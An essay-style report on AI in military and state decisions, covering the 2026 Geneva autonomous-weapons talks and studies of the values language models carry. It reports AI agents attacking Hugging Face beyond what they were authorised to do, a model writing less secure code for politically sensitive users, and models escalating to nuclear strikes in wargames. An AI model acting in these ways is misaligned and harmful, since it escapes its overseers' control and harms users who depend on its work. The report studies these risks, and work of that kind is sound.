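The statement protects the president's formal authority over a launch, but real authority also depends on the warning the president receives, perhaps with only minutes to respond. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. If an AI system had merged the satellite and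 radar data into one high-confidence assessment, he might not have had a second source to check or a reason to doubt the warning.

An earlier commitment, made in 2022 by the United States, Britain and France, covers this better. They promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which includes the warning as well as the launch. But involvement is still a weak requirement, since the analyst who used a chatbot to report on the Chinese ship's cargo was also involved.

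### The Geneva weapons talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The existing laws of war apply to them, so an attacker must still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. States have discussed further rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains.

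By September 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. They agreed only after American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check targets an AI had chosen in advance before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*. That requirement might have done more to protect real human authority than anything else in the talks. The talks cover only autonomous weapons, so they exclude Maven and Lavender, where a person approves each strike, even if the approval takes 20 seconds.

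In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Turkish outlet A News. That is more states than belong to the weapons convention. But the committee votes by majority and can't oblige any state to negotiate.

The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva the following month. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules, and RBC-Ukraine reports that they wanted a treaty within a year. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition that favours one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

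The United States opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules and suggested a five-year timetable. Diplomats told the Guardian, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine, that the American delegation sought a statement everyone could accept, while the Russian delegation stalled and didn't act in good faith. On the first day, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the EU and campaign groups, which pushed the talks into informal sessions. It later demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, which the aggregator Head Topics published before the final deal. Israel also opposed the treaty supporters' approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

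Among the other states, military powers took different positions. RBC-Ukraine lists China and Ukraine among those that supported a new protocol or were willing to, although in 2021 China wanted to ban only the use of such weapons. Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. RBC-Ukraine puts France in that group too, but Head Topics says it wanted a mix of binding and voluntary provisions. Some delegates argued that the existing laws of war are enough. They have a point about the principles, but those laws don't specify how long a person must look at a target or what she must know about the weapon.

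The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Its example of a predictable weapon is a bullet, whose path a soldier can judge before firing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Such a ban would take some weapons out of use altogether, so it wouldn't depend on an attentive reviewer. It would still need a test for "unpredictable" that accounts for how a learned model's behaviour depends on where an army uses it.

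Early on 21 November, the conference agreed to give the experts two more years. They are to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to A News. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the final text says "elaborate". The previous Review Conference, in 2021, had also told states to "elaborate" possible measures, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The new mandate is firmer because it refers to an instrument and has an end date. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

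Decisions in 2028 will again require consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol then too. Supporters could avoid the veto by negotiating through the General Assembly or on their own, as states did when they banned antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and Israel never joined the mine ban, and they could stay out of this treaty as well.

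## Whose values a model carries

Laws on human oversight mostly specify who must approve a decision. If that person usually follows the system's proposals, the result also depends on what the system favours. Here, a system carries values if it consistently favours some outcomes, people or countries over others, even when the wording or the example changes. It doesn't need beliefs or feelings to do this. For instance, a model that summarises asylum interviews might regularly keep what the police said and leave out what the applicant's relatives said. Caseworkers would then read summaries that give the police more weight than the relatives.

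Even narrow predictive models can carry values. A targeting model, for example, has a built-in balance between missing threats and killing civilians. A language model has many more priorities like this, and nobody wrote most of them down.

### Foreign publics, developers and governments

A model picks up the outlook of another country's public from the text it is trained on. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about half the text on the internet is in English. A model trained on internet text may judge divorce or casual sex much as Americans do, although nobody at the company that built it decided that it should.

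A foreign developer adds its own choices to a model, such as which answers count as harmful. Sometimes developers make these choices openly. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reports that the makers of Teuken, a German model, designed it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do.

A foreign government can also make demands about a model's values. In 2023, China told its AI companies that their models must stick to "core socialist values", which The Washington Times (2025) calls a euphemism for supporting the ruling party's narratives. A milder US presidential order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't cover sales to other customers, but a company might find it easier to make one version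 for everybody.

These influences can differ within a single model, which might answer like an American about divorce and like a Chinese official about Taiwan.

AI systems sometimes act in ways that reflect nobody's values. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, they went beyond what OpenAI had authorised, and no public or government had asked for the attack. This was a failure of control, which can happen as easily with a domestic system as with a foreign one.

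### How values enter

A language model first learns to predict text. If most of the articles in its training data call a certain protest a riot, the model becomes more likely to use the word "riot" when it writes about that protest. Developers influence this stage by choosing which texts to include. They may also train a new model on an older one's answers, and the new model can pick up the older one's outlook along with its skills. Haslett and colleagues mention OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this using OpenAI's models.

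In post-training, developers often turn people's judgements into scores. Suppose raters compare two answers about the protest, one that stresses the protesters' rights and one that stresses public order, and 70 per cent prefer the answer about order. A standard statistical model gives that answer a score higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The developer then trains the model to produce higher-scoring answers without drifting too far from how it wrote before. The effect is easiest to express in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. In the ideal case:

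new log-odds = old log-odds + 0.85 / *β*

Here *β* sets how strongly the training resists change. If the model started out equally likely to give either answer and *β* is 0.25, the log-odds rise from 0 to 3.4, and the model stresses order 97 per cent of the time. Real training only approximates this calculation, but the example shows how a 70 per cent majority among raters can become near-unanimity in the model, perhaps without the developer meaning to take a side.

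After a model is trained, either the vendor or the buyer can write instructions for it. These are very effective at making a model take a named side. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, asked models to choose between American and Chinese accounts of historical events. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese account 19 per cent of the time by default, and 95 per cent when told it was a Chinese patriot. Asking it to be unbiased barely changed its answers.

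Filters are programs, separate from the model, that block certain questions or answers. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by Human Rights in China, describes how Chinese platforms build political values into a model during training and add keyword filters on top. A buyer who runs the model on its own computers avoids the vendor's online filter but keeps whatever the model learned in training.

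The language of the prompt can also change the answer, because a model learns about each subject from different texts in each language. The fact-checking site StopFake describes an audit that put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek's replies in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its Russian replies endorsed Kremlin talking points. DeepSeek could have picked up those claims from Russian training text, so the replies do not prove that Beijing ordered them.

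### General moral outlook

Chinese and American models give similar answers to broad moral questions. Haslett and colleagues gave ten models from each country two surveys. One has 36 statements about values such as loyalty, fairness and care for others. In the other, part of the World Values Survey, people rate 19 actions, including divorce and the death penalty, from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". Each model answered 20 times under each set of conditions. The researchers compared the averages with the answers of about 500 people from each country on the first survey and more than 2,300 from each on the second.

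All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The researchers measured how closely a model's pattern of high and low ratings matched a person's, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the World Values questions, models scored about 0.30 higher with American respondents than with Chinese ones, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Prompting in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap a little.

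A few questions account for much of the gap. Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex harder to justify than Americans and the models did, and corporal punishment and claiming benefits without being entitled to them easier to justify. On the first survey, the main difference was in care for others, which Americans and the models rated highly and Chinese respondents rated only average. Haslett and colleagues suggest that post-training may contribute, because developers everywhere train models to be harmless, and avoiding harm is close to what the survey measures as care.

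The World Values result covers only 15 models in the basic comparison, because the other five refused to answer some items. It is still more convincing than the result from the first survey, which doesn't separate Chinese and American respondents well. On that survey, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, although the models leaned towards Americans far more strongly than those averages did.

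### Politicians and historical disputes

Differences between countries are clearer when the subject is political. Buyl and colleagues tested 19 models with the names of 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in up to six languages. They first asked each model to describe the person. In a new conversation, they showed the model its description and asked how positively the writer seemed to view that person. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, because nothing in the first request suggests that opinions are being tested.

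The descriptions varied with the language and with the region the model came from. Western models gave relatively positive descriptions of people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably. This comparison combines the effects of language and origin, so it shows the largest differences. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the differences could come from how strictly each model graded.

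Models from companies in the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok towards people associated with inclusion and sustainability, but less favourable towards those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The companies' own choices might explain this difference, but national culture can't, since both companies are American. Buyl and colleagues could not identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they make their models.

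The study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Tijl De Bie, a co-author, told Dolan that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use these models (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026).

A model doesn't always favour the country where it was developed. For each of 109 historical events, Salnikov and colleagues wrote a neutral description and two conflicting national accounts. Models could choose either account or answer that both were right or both wrong. On disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81 per cent of the time. GigaChat, from the Russian state-controlled bank Sberbank, chose it 71 per cent of the time, and also chose American accounts over Soviet ones in 64 per cent of its answers. On the US-China disputes, Alibaba's Qwen most often called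 both accounts equally correct, but it chose the American account slightly more often than the Chinese one.

The evidence is thin, since only 14 of the events involved the United States and China, and the researchers used other language models to help write some of the accounts. A model might have rejected an account because it was badly argued. But a Russian model's preference for the American version of the Cold War is hard to explain by its developer's nationality or the Russian government's wishes, and English-language text is a likelier source.

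### Before and after post-training

Researchers can look for the effect of post-training by comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the chatbot that the same developer made from it. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compares seven such pairs of small models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about a dispute between two countries and had each model choose which country acted more justifiably. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. They inserted different pairs of countries and swapped their roles, so that the same country was sometimes the intruder and sometimes the defender.

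Bladon and Bent reported the results in log-odds. Qwen's base model scored −0.15 towards China, which is close to neutral. Its chatbot scored +2.91, favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1. Most of the other base models were also near neutral, and six of the seven pairs of base model and chatbot shifted in the direction they expected from the developer's home region.

For a Western company, that direction means only that the model leans away from China, not that it favours the developer's own country. Mistral, a French model, disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and mildly favoured it in French (+0.45).

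Six out of seven is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight if each model were equally likely to move either way. Two of the starting points are doubtful. Mistral's base model almost never answered with one of the two permitted letters, and the base version of GLM, a Chinese model, behaved as if it had already been through some post-training. Qwen was the only Chinese chatbot that clearly favoured China at the end. GLM and Baichuan finished close to neutral, and Yi had moved slightly against China.

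The Qwen comparison is strong evidence that post-training can create a national preference, or at least bring out one that a multiple-choice question failed to detect in the base model. Bladon and Bent cannot tell whether Alibaba intended the change, because training a chatbot to be helpful or harmless could have caused it as a side effect. It would therefore not be enough for a public agency to inspect the training text, even if the vendor allowed it.

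### Censorship and state narratives

The scenarios in Bladon and Bent's experiment leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where the Chinese government's demands are strongest. Other tests concentrate on these subjects. Promptfoo, a company that sells tools for testing AI, asked DeepSeek's model 1,156 questions on sensitive topics, and the model refused to answer 85 per cent of them, according to The Washington Times. Users can easily see a refusal, but they may not notice when a fluent answer repeats a government's position, particularly if they don't know the subject.

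The US government measured this second behaviour in 2025, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This part of the evaluation used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security site iHLS.

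The underlying rates are lower than "four times" might suggest. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 went along with misleading party talking points in 12 per cent of its Chinese answers and 5 per cent of its English ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. Ticong adds that CAISI ran the models itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service, so the pattern must come from the models, not an outside filter.

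CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures should not be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek because the questions changed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, covers the newer model's abilities and cost but gives no result on censorship.

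CAISI is hardly a neutral judge. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and used it to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. NIST's summary mentions no equivalent test of whether American models repeat misleading claims by the US government. A ministry in Brazil or Kenya, where American and Chinese models are both foreign, would want both tests.

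Researchers in Taiwan reached a similar result with a different method. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions, without names or dates, and put them to a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model. DeepSeek's answers contained more propaganda than OpenAI's. They contained the most in simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, less in traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses, and almost none in English. Some of the propaganda appeared in answers about culture and daily life, where readers would be less likely to expect it.

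These researchers also have a stake in the matter. Their main grader, another OpenAI model, was about 80 per cent accurate in a pilot. The grader labelled an answer propaganda if it showed even a weak sign of any one of five features, such as slogans or one-sided sourcing. That probably inflates the totals, but it doesn't explain why the same model scored so much lower when tested in English.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

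Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models respond like Americans, while CAISI found that they repeat the Communist Party's claims. Both findings can be right. A model could, for example, answer 95 per cent of moral and political questions as a typical American would, and give Beijing's position on the remaining 5 per cent, which concern Taiwan, Tiananmen and a few other matters. It would look American in a survey about divorce and loyalty, but like an arm of the Chinese state in a test made up only of the sensitive questions.

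The choice of survey questions widens the difference. Haslett and colleagues note that the World Values Survey lacks Chinese data for some sections, including questions about political regimes and security. Their comparison therefore uses ethical questions and largely avoids the subjects on which the Chinese government has the most to say.

Researchers also use different baselines. Haslett and colleagues compare models with people, Buyl and colleagues compare models with one another, and Bladon and Bent compare a model with its earlier self. A Chinese chatbot could therefore be more favourable to Chinese leaders than an American chatbot, yet still be closer in its values to the American public than to the Chinese public. Similarly, GLM moved 1.36 points towards China during post-training but ended almost exactly neutral.

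The findings on Qwen show that results depend heavily on the method. It was the most pro-China chatbot in Bladon and Bent's experiment, yet Buyl and colleagues describe it as far more internationally oriented than Baidu's model. In the test by Salnikov and colleagues, its answers sometimes favored American history over Chinese history. Bladon and Bent used a version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a tenth the size of the version in the other two studies. A buyer can't assume that all of a brand's models have the same values.

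### Are the answers stable?

Many researchers doubt that questionnaires measure values at all, because a model's answers can change with the order of the options or a small change in wording. A Brazilian study also found that all 21 models it tested shifted towards the user's political leaning (La Banca, 2026, *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*). If values are stable patterns, answers that change this easily aren't evidence of them.

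Some of the results above are fragile. When Salnikov and colleagues stated which country each historical account belonged to, GigaChat's preference for the American account fell from 71 to 14 per cent, and it mostly called both accounts equally correct. For each scenario, Bladon and Bent asked both which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should change its answer between the two questions. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed this test consistently across models and languages, and the main results come from those 31. With a looser standard, 75 scenarios passed and the direction of the results stayed the same.

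Qwen's preference for China also persisted in several other checks. Rewording the question in three ways changed the preference's strength by up to about 30 per cent but never reversed it. Telling Qwen to be as neutral as possible lowered its score on the question about who was more justified from 3.09 to 1.37. Qwen showed the same pattern with invented countries, favouring one called Zhaodong and disfavouring one called Bretherland.

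But Qwen's preference was much weaker when Bladon and Bent asked each chatbot for a sentence or two of reasoning before its answer. Qwen's score fell from 2.91 to 0.84, and it split its final choices almost evenly between China and the other country. An agency that asks for written reasons might therefore see little of the leaning that the multiple-choice test detected. Asking for reasoning doesn't always help, though, because it strengthened the preferences of Google's Gemma and of GLM.

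Another way around the problem is to avoid asking models for their opinions. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight recent models to translate a recipe into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without naming a language. They made the request in 17 languages and collected 15,680 responses. Claude and GPT-5 were the most likely to ask which language the user meant, but models often chose one without asking. When they translated for someone writing in Ukrainian or Georgian, all eight tended to pick Russian. No model defaulted to the language of its own developer's country.

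A single charged word was enough to make models draw a political inference during a routine task, often without telling the user. The choice of Russian may only reflect which wars a model's training text discusses most, so it doesn't show that the model condemns Russia. Indirect tests make it harder for a model to give the answer its user seems to want, but their results are also harder to interpret. An immigration service would learn more by taking an asylum claim from its own files, submitting it many times with only the applicant's country changed, and checking whether the recommendation changes too.

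## Whether a model's values change what it decides

Suppose a grid operator must cut 100 megawatts of demand and can disconnect either of two districts. District A is mostly factories. Cutting it costs $5 million an hour in lost output and leaves 2,000 people without power. District B is mostly housing, so cutting it costs only $1 million an hour but leaves 60,000 people without power. To compare the two, somebody has to put a dollar value, *w*, on one person's hour without power. The hourly cost of each cut is then:

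A: 5,000,000 + 2,000*w*

B: 1,000,000 + 60,000*w*

The costs are equal when 58,000*w* = 4,000,000, or when *w* is about $69. The operator should cut B if *w* is lower and A if it is higher. No measurement of the grid can determine *w*, because *w* expresses how much people's comfort and safety matter compared with factory output. Whoever sets *w* decides which district loses power, even if an engineer approves the cut afterwards.

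### Weights hidden in objectives

A program that only minimises lost output has a *w* of zero, whether or not its designers thought about it. Engineers can make such weights visible. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) describes a scheme that gives each load on the network a criticality value between 0 and 1 and disconnects the least critical loads first. Someone still has to choose the values, and a utility with 3,000 local lines might ask a general-purpose language model to draft them from a customer list. The model would then decide whether a care home ranks above a data centre, and the engineer checking its work might not notice that decision among 3,000 plausible numbers.

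Models seem to act on priorities that nobody asked for. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) tested AI agents that operate websites and apps. Without instructions about values, the agents leaned towards frugality and conformity, and in shopping tasks they concentrated on prices and ratings. Running a grid is very different from shopping, but a similar focus on cost would mean a low *w*.

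A difference in values changes the decision only if it puts the models on opposite sides of the threshold. Models with a *w* of $10 and $60 would both cut B. If one district were worse on both counts, every positive *w* would lead to the same decision. Values therefore matter most in close cases where two aims conflict.

In targeting, the equivalent of *w* is the civilian harm that a commander will accept for a given military gain. Suppose software scores each target by its military value minus *k* times the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. One target has a value of 10, and striking it would probably kill four civilians. Another has a value of 6, and striking it would probably kill none. The first ranks higher if *k* is below 1 and the second if *k* is above 1, but the officers who work through the list may not know that *k* exists.

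A benefits agency has to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments. If it considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful payment, it should refuse a claim only when the chance that the claimant isn't entitled is above 0.8. If it considers them equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If 3 per cent of 100,000 claims fall between those thresholds, the outcome of 3,000 claims depends on which ratio the agency uses. A language model that recommends refusal or payment without being given a ratio is in effect using its own.

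### One policy, four endorsers

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises research finding that a model's stated preferences and its choices often diverge. Surveys of a model's opinions therefore can't show how much weight it will give each factor in a decision, though experiments on its recommendations come closer to showing this.

In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate two dull but useful policies from 0 to 100. One would create a shared customs platform for small exporters, and the other a shared platform for reporting cyberattacks. Only the final sentence of the text varied. It said that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the policy. Each model rated every combination of policy and supporter ten times with only a number, and ten more times with a short justification. The table gives the average for the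 two policies, with the number-only score first and the justified score second.

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

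These gaps are big enough to change a decision. If a ministry used GPT-5's scores without justifications and advanced only proposals rated 70 or higher, it would advance the policy when the United States backed it and drop the same policy when China did. If it used the scores given with justifications, the Chinese-backed version would narrowly advance.

The subject mattered too, at least for Claude. It rated the customs platform 8 points lower with Chinese support than with American support, and the cyber platform about 27 points lower.

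DeepSeek's scores don't fit the idea that models favor their developers' countries, which could otherwise explain why the American models gave China and Russia lower scores. DeepSeek barely distinguished between the four endorsers when it gave only a number, but it marked China and Russia down heavily when it had to explain its score. In Bladon and Bent's experiment, asking for reasons weakened Qwen's preference for China. Asking for reasons may change a model's score, so an agency can't assume that it will only reveal how the model reached that score.

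Some of the penalty may be reasonable. A government might distrust a cyber-reporting platform that Russia supports, and the models' justifications mention surveillance and data security. Chupilkin accepts that such concerns can be relevant. But how much to trust China or the United States is a political judgement, and Brazil's government may not share the one built into the model. An official who sees only the score won't know that it reflects a political judgement.

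The experiment covers only two policies. Ten answers to the same prompt show how consistently a model answers that prompt, but not how it would judge other policies, such as a dam or a trade deal. Still, the penalties are too large and regular to be random variation in the scores.

### Recommendations on war and diplomacy

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built a much larger test with the company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios for *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* and varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country declares a border treaty void, and the model must advise it either to accept the existing border or to send troops into the disputed area.

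The seven models differed most on the use of force. Alibaba's Qwen2 and the smaller of Meta's two Llama models recommended it most often, and OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended it least often. The smaller Llama chose force 26 per cent more often than the larger one. Differences between models on intervention, cooperation and alliances were not statistically significant.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. When the only choice was between force and restraint, Qwen2, the smaller Llama and Google's Gemini advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The gap is hard to interpret because nobody knows the right answer to these scenarios. A model might recommend force to the United States more often because its training text describes many American interventions, or because it predicts that a stronger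 army will win. Gemini's preference for force also depended on the options available. When the researchers added a threat of force as a third option, Gemini mostly chose that.

CSIS later tested DeepSeek-V3 as well. Its paper *Hawkish AI?* describes a "troubling tendency" towards escalation that DeepSeek shares with other Chinese models such as Qwen2. But the results don't suggest that this tendency comes from a model's nationality, because DeepSeek's recommendations on escalation were also similar to those of two American models, Gemini and the smaller Llama. A ministry that chose a model by nationality could easily end up with one of the more aggressive ones.

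*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) criticises the CSIS benchmark for having no standard for an unbiased answer. The researchers used 722 records from the UN Security Council instead. In one test, four models voted on 66 failed resolutions as if they represented each of the five permanent members, and the researchers compared the results with the real votes. When representing the Western members, the models were more supportive of the resolutions than those countries had been. A diplomat who used such a model to predict support for a draft resolution could therefore overestimate Western support.

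In another test, Choi and colleagues took resolutions that the Council had adopted, told the models that one permanent member had vetoed them, and asked which. The models named Russia disproportionately often. The researchers count this as bias because no member had vetoed any of these resolutions. That seems too strict, since Russia has used its veto more than any other member and is a sensible guess for anyone who accepts the false premise. Across the five tests, the four models, one of which was a newer version of Qwen, leaned against China and Russia and in favour of the United States, Britain and France.

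### Simulated crises

Wargames can show how a model behaves when a rival responds, which a single recommendation can't. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran wargames in which copies of one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, and the researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for peace-making to 60 for a nuclear strike.

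In games that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5 averaged 20.9, GPT-4 averaged 9.8, and Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 were both below 5. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, none for GPT-4 and Claude, and about 7 per cent for the base version of GPT-4, which had no post-training. These models are now obsolete, but the comparison is still useful because it links post-training to a model's actions as well as its words. In this case, the developer's influence made the model far less violent.

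In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war, and Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times because a random accident built into the game had escalated a less extreme choice.

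The models made no concessions in more than 300 turns of the game, even when they were losing. They had eight options for conceding, ranging from a minimal concession to complete surrender. They sometimes reduced the violence, but went no further than returning to the starting position.

Deadlines produced the largest change. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. An army that tested it only in open-ended exercises might have concluded that it was too timid. The games with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. But the change within this one model was larger than the differences between the three models.

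Playing a leader in a game also differs from advising a real one. A model that has learned from thrillers and books on nuclear strategy may be writing a dramatic story. The games reward winning, too, so a player that gave up territory to prevent a war would be scored as losing. The results are a good reason not to put a language model in charge of a crisis, but they don't measure how often one would recommend a nuclear strike to a real general.

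### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that politics can affect even how a model writes software, which seems less open to political influence than advising on a war. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase in the instructions about who the code was for, which had no bearing on the task.

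Without any such phrase, 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 per cent did. There were 250 programs for each combination of phrases, so the number with serious flaws rose from about 48 to 68. Mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, though it had often worked out a detailed plan first. Western models almost always wrote the code.

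CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations, so one or two differences as large as the Tibetan one could have arisen by chance, but chance does not explain well why the differences cluster around subjects Beijing considers sensitive. Another language model graded the code, and its grades were 91 per cent accurate in a human check of 85 programs. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's model directly, so an outside filter could not have caused the differences.

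CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained its model to sabotage anyone. It suggests that training on the Communist Party's positions may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that the association spread to unrelated work. If so, neither the developer nor the government wanted the flaws, and a buyer who asked either about sabotage could get an honest denial. Testing the code protects a utility better, because it can catch a dangerous flaw whatever caused it.

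### Whether instructions override a model's leanings

A buyer may be able to change what a model decides just by instructing it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the wargame by Rivera and colleagues with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they asked the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped launching nuclear strikes. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent.

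Reducing the randomness of the model's answers almost to zero lowered the escalation score by 48 per cent, so some of the apparent aggression in these games may be random. A model that picks at random from a list that includes a nuclear strike will eventually pick it, and one strike scores as much as five acts of non-violent escalation.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result is encouraging, but it comes from a single small model, and they didn't measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their aims. The approach also depends on knowing which leaning to correct. Anyone planning a wargame will think of escalation, but an official who asks a model to rate a customs platform is much less likely to tell it to ignore who supports the platform.

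General appeals to values are less reliable than specific instructions. Asking Qwen and GPT-4o-mini to be neutral had a limited effect. In the study of agents that operate websites, researchers told some agents to favour sustainability or tradition. The agents discussed their assigned value at length but often chose whatever the page promoted or discounted.

A number leaves less room for interpretation. If the grid company sets the weight *w* at $60 and an ordinary optimisation program does the calculation, a language model's opinions about factories and families don't affect it. Cutting A costs $5.12 million an hour and cutting B costs $4.6 million, so the program cuts B. The objection is strongest here, and it probably applies to most of what utilities do with AI now, such as forecasting demand.

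The language model could still affect the result through its estimates. If it estimated District B's lost output at $1.6 million instead of $1 million, the cost of cutting B would rise to $5.2 million and the program would cut A. The company can check such an estimate against sales records, but it can't check a judgement about the worth of an hour's electricity that way. The risk grows when a model supplies both the estimates and the weights, or when the objective is as vague as keeping the network stable through the evening.

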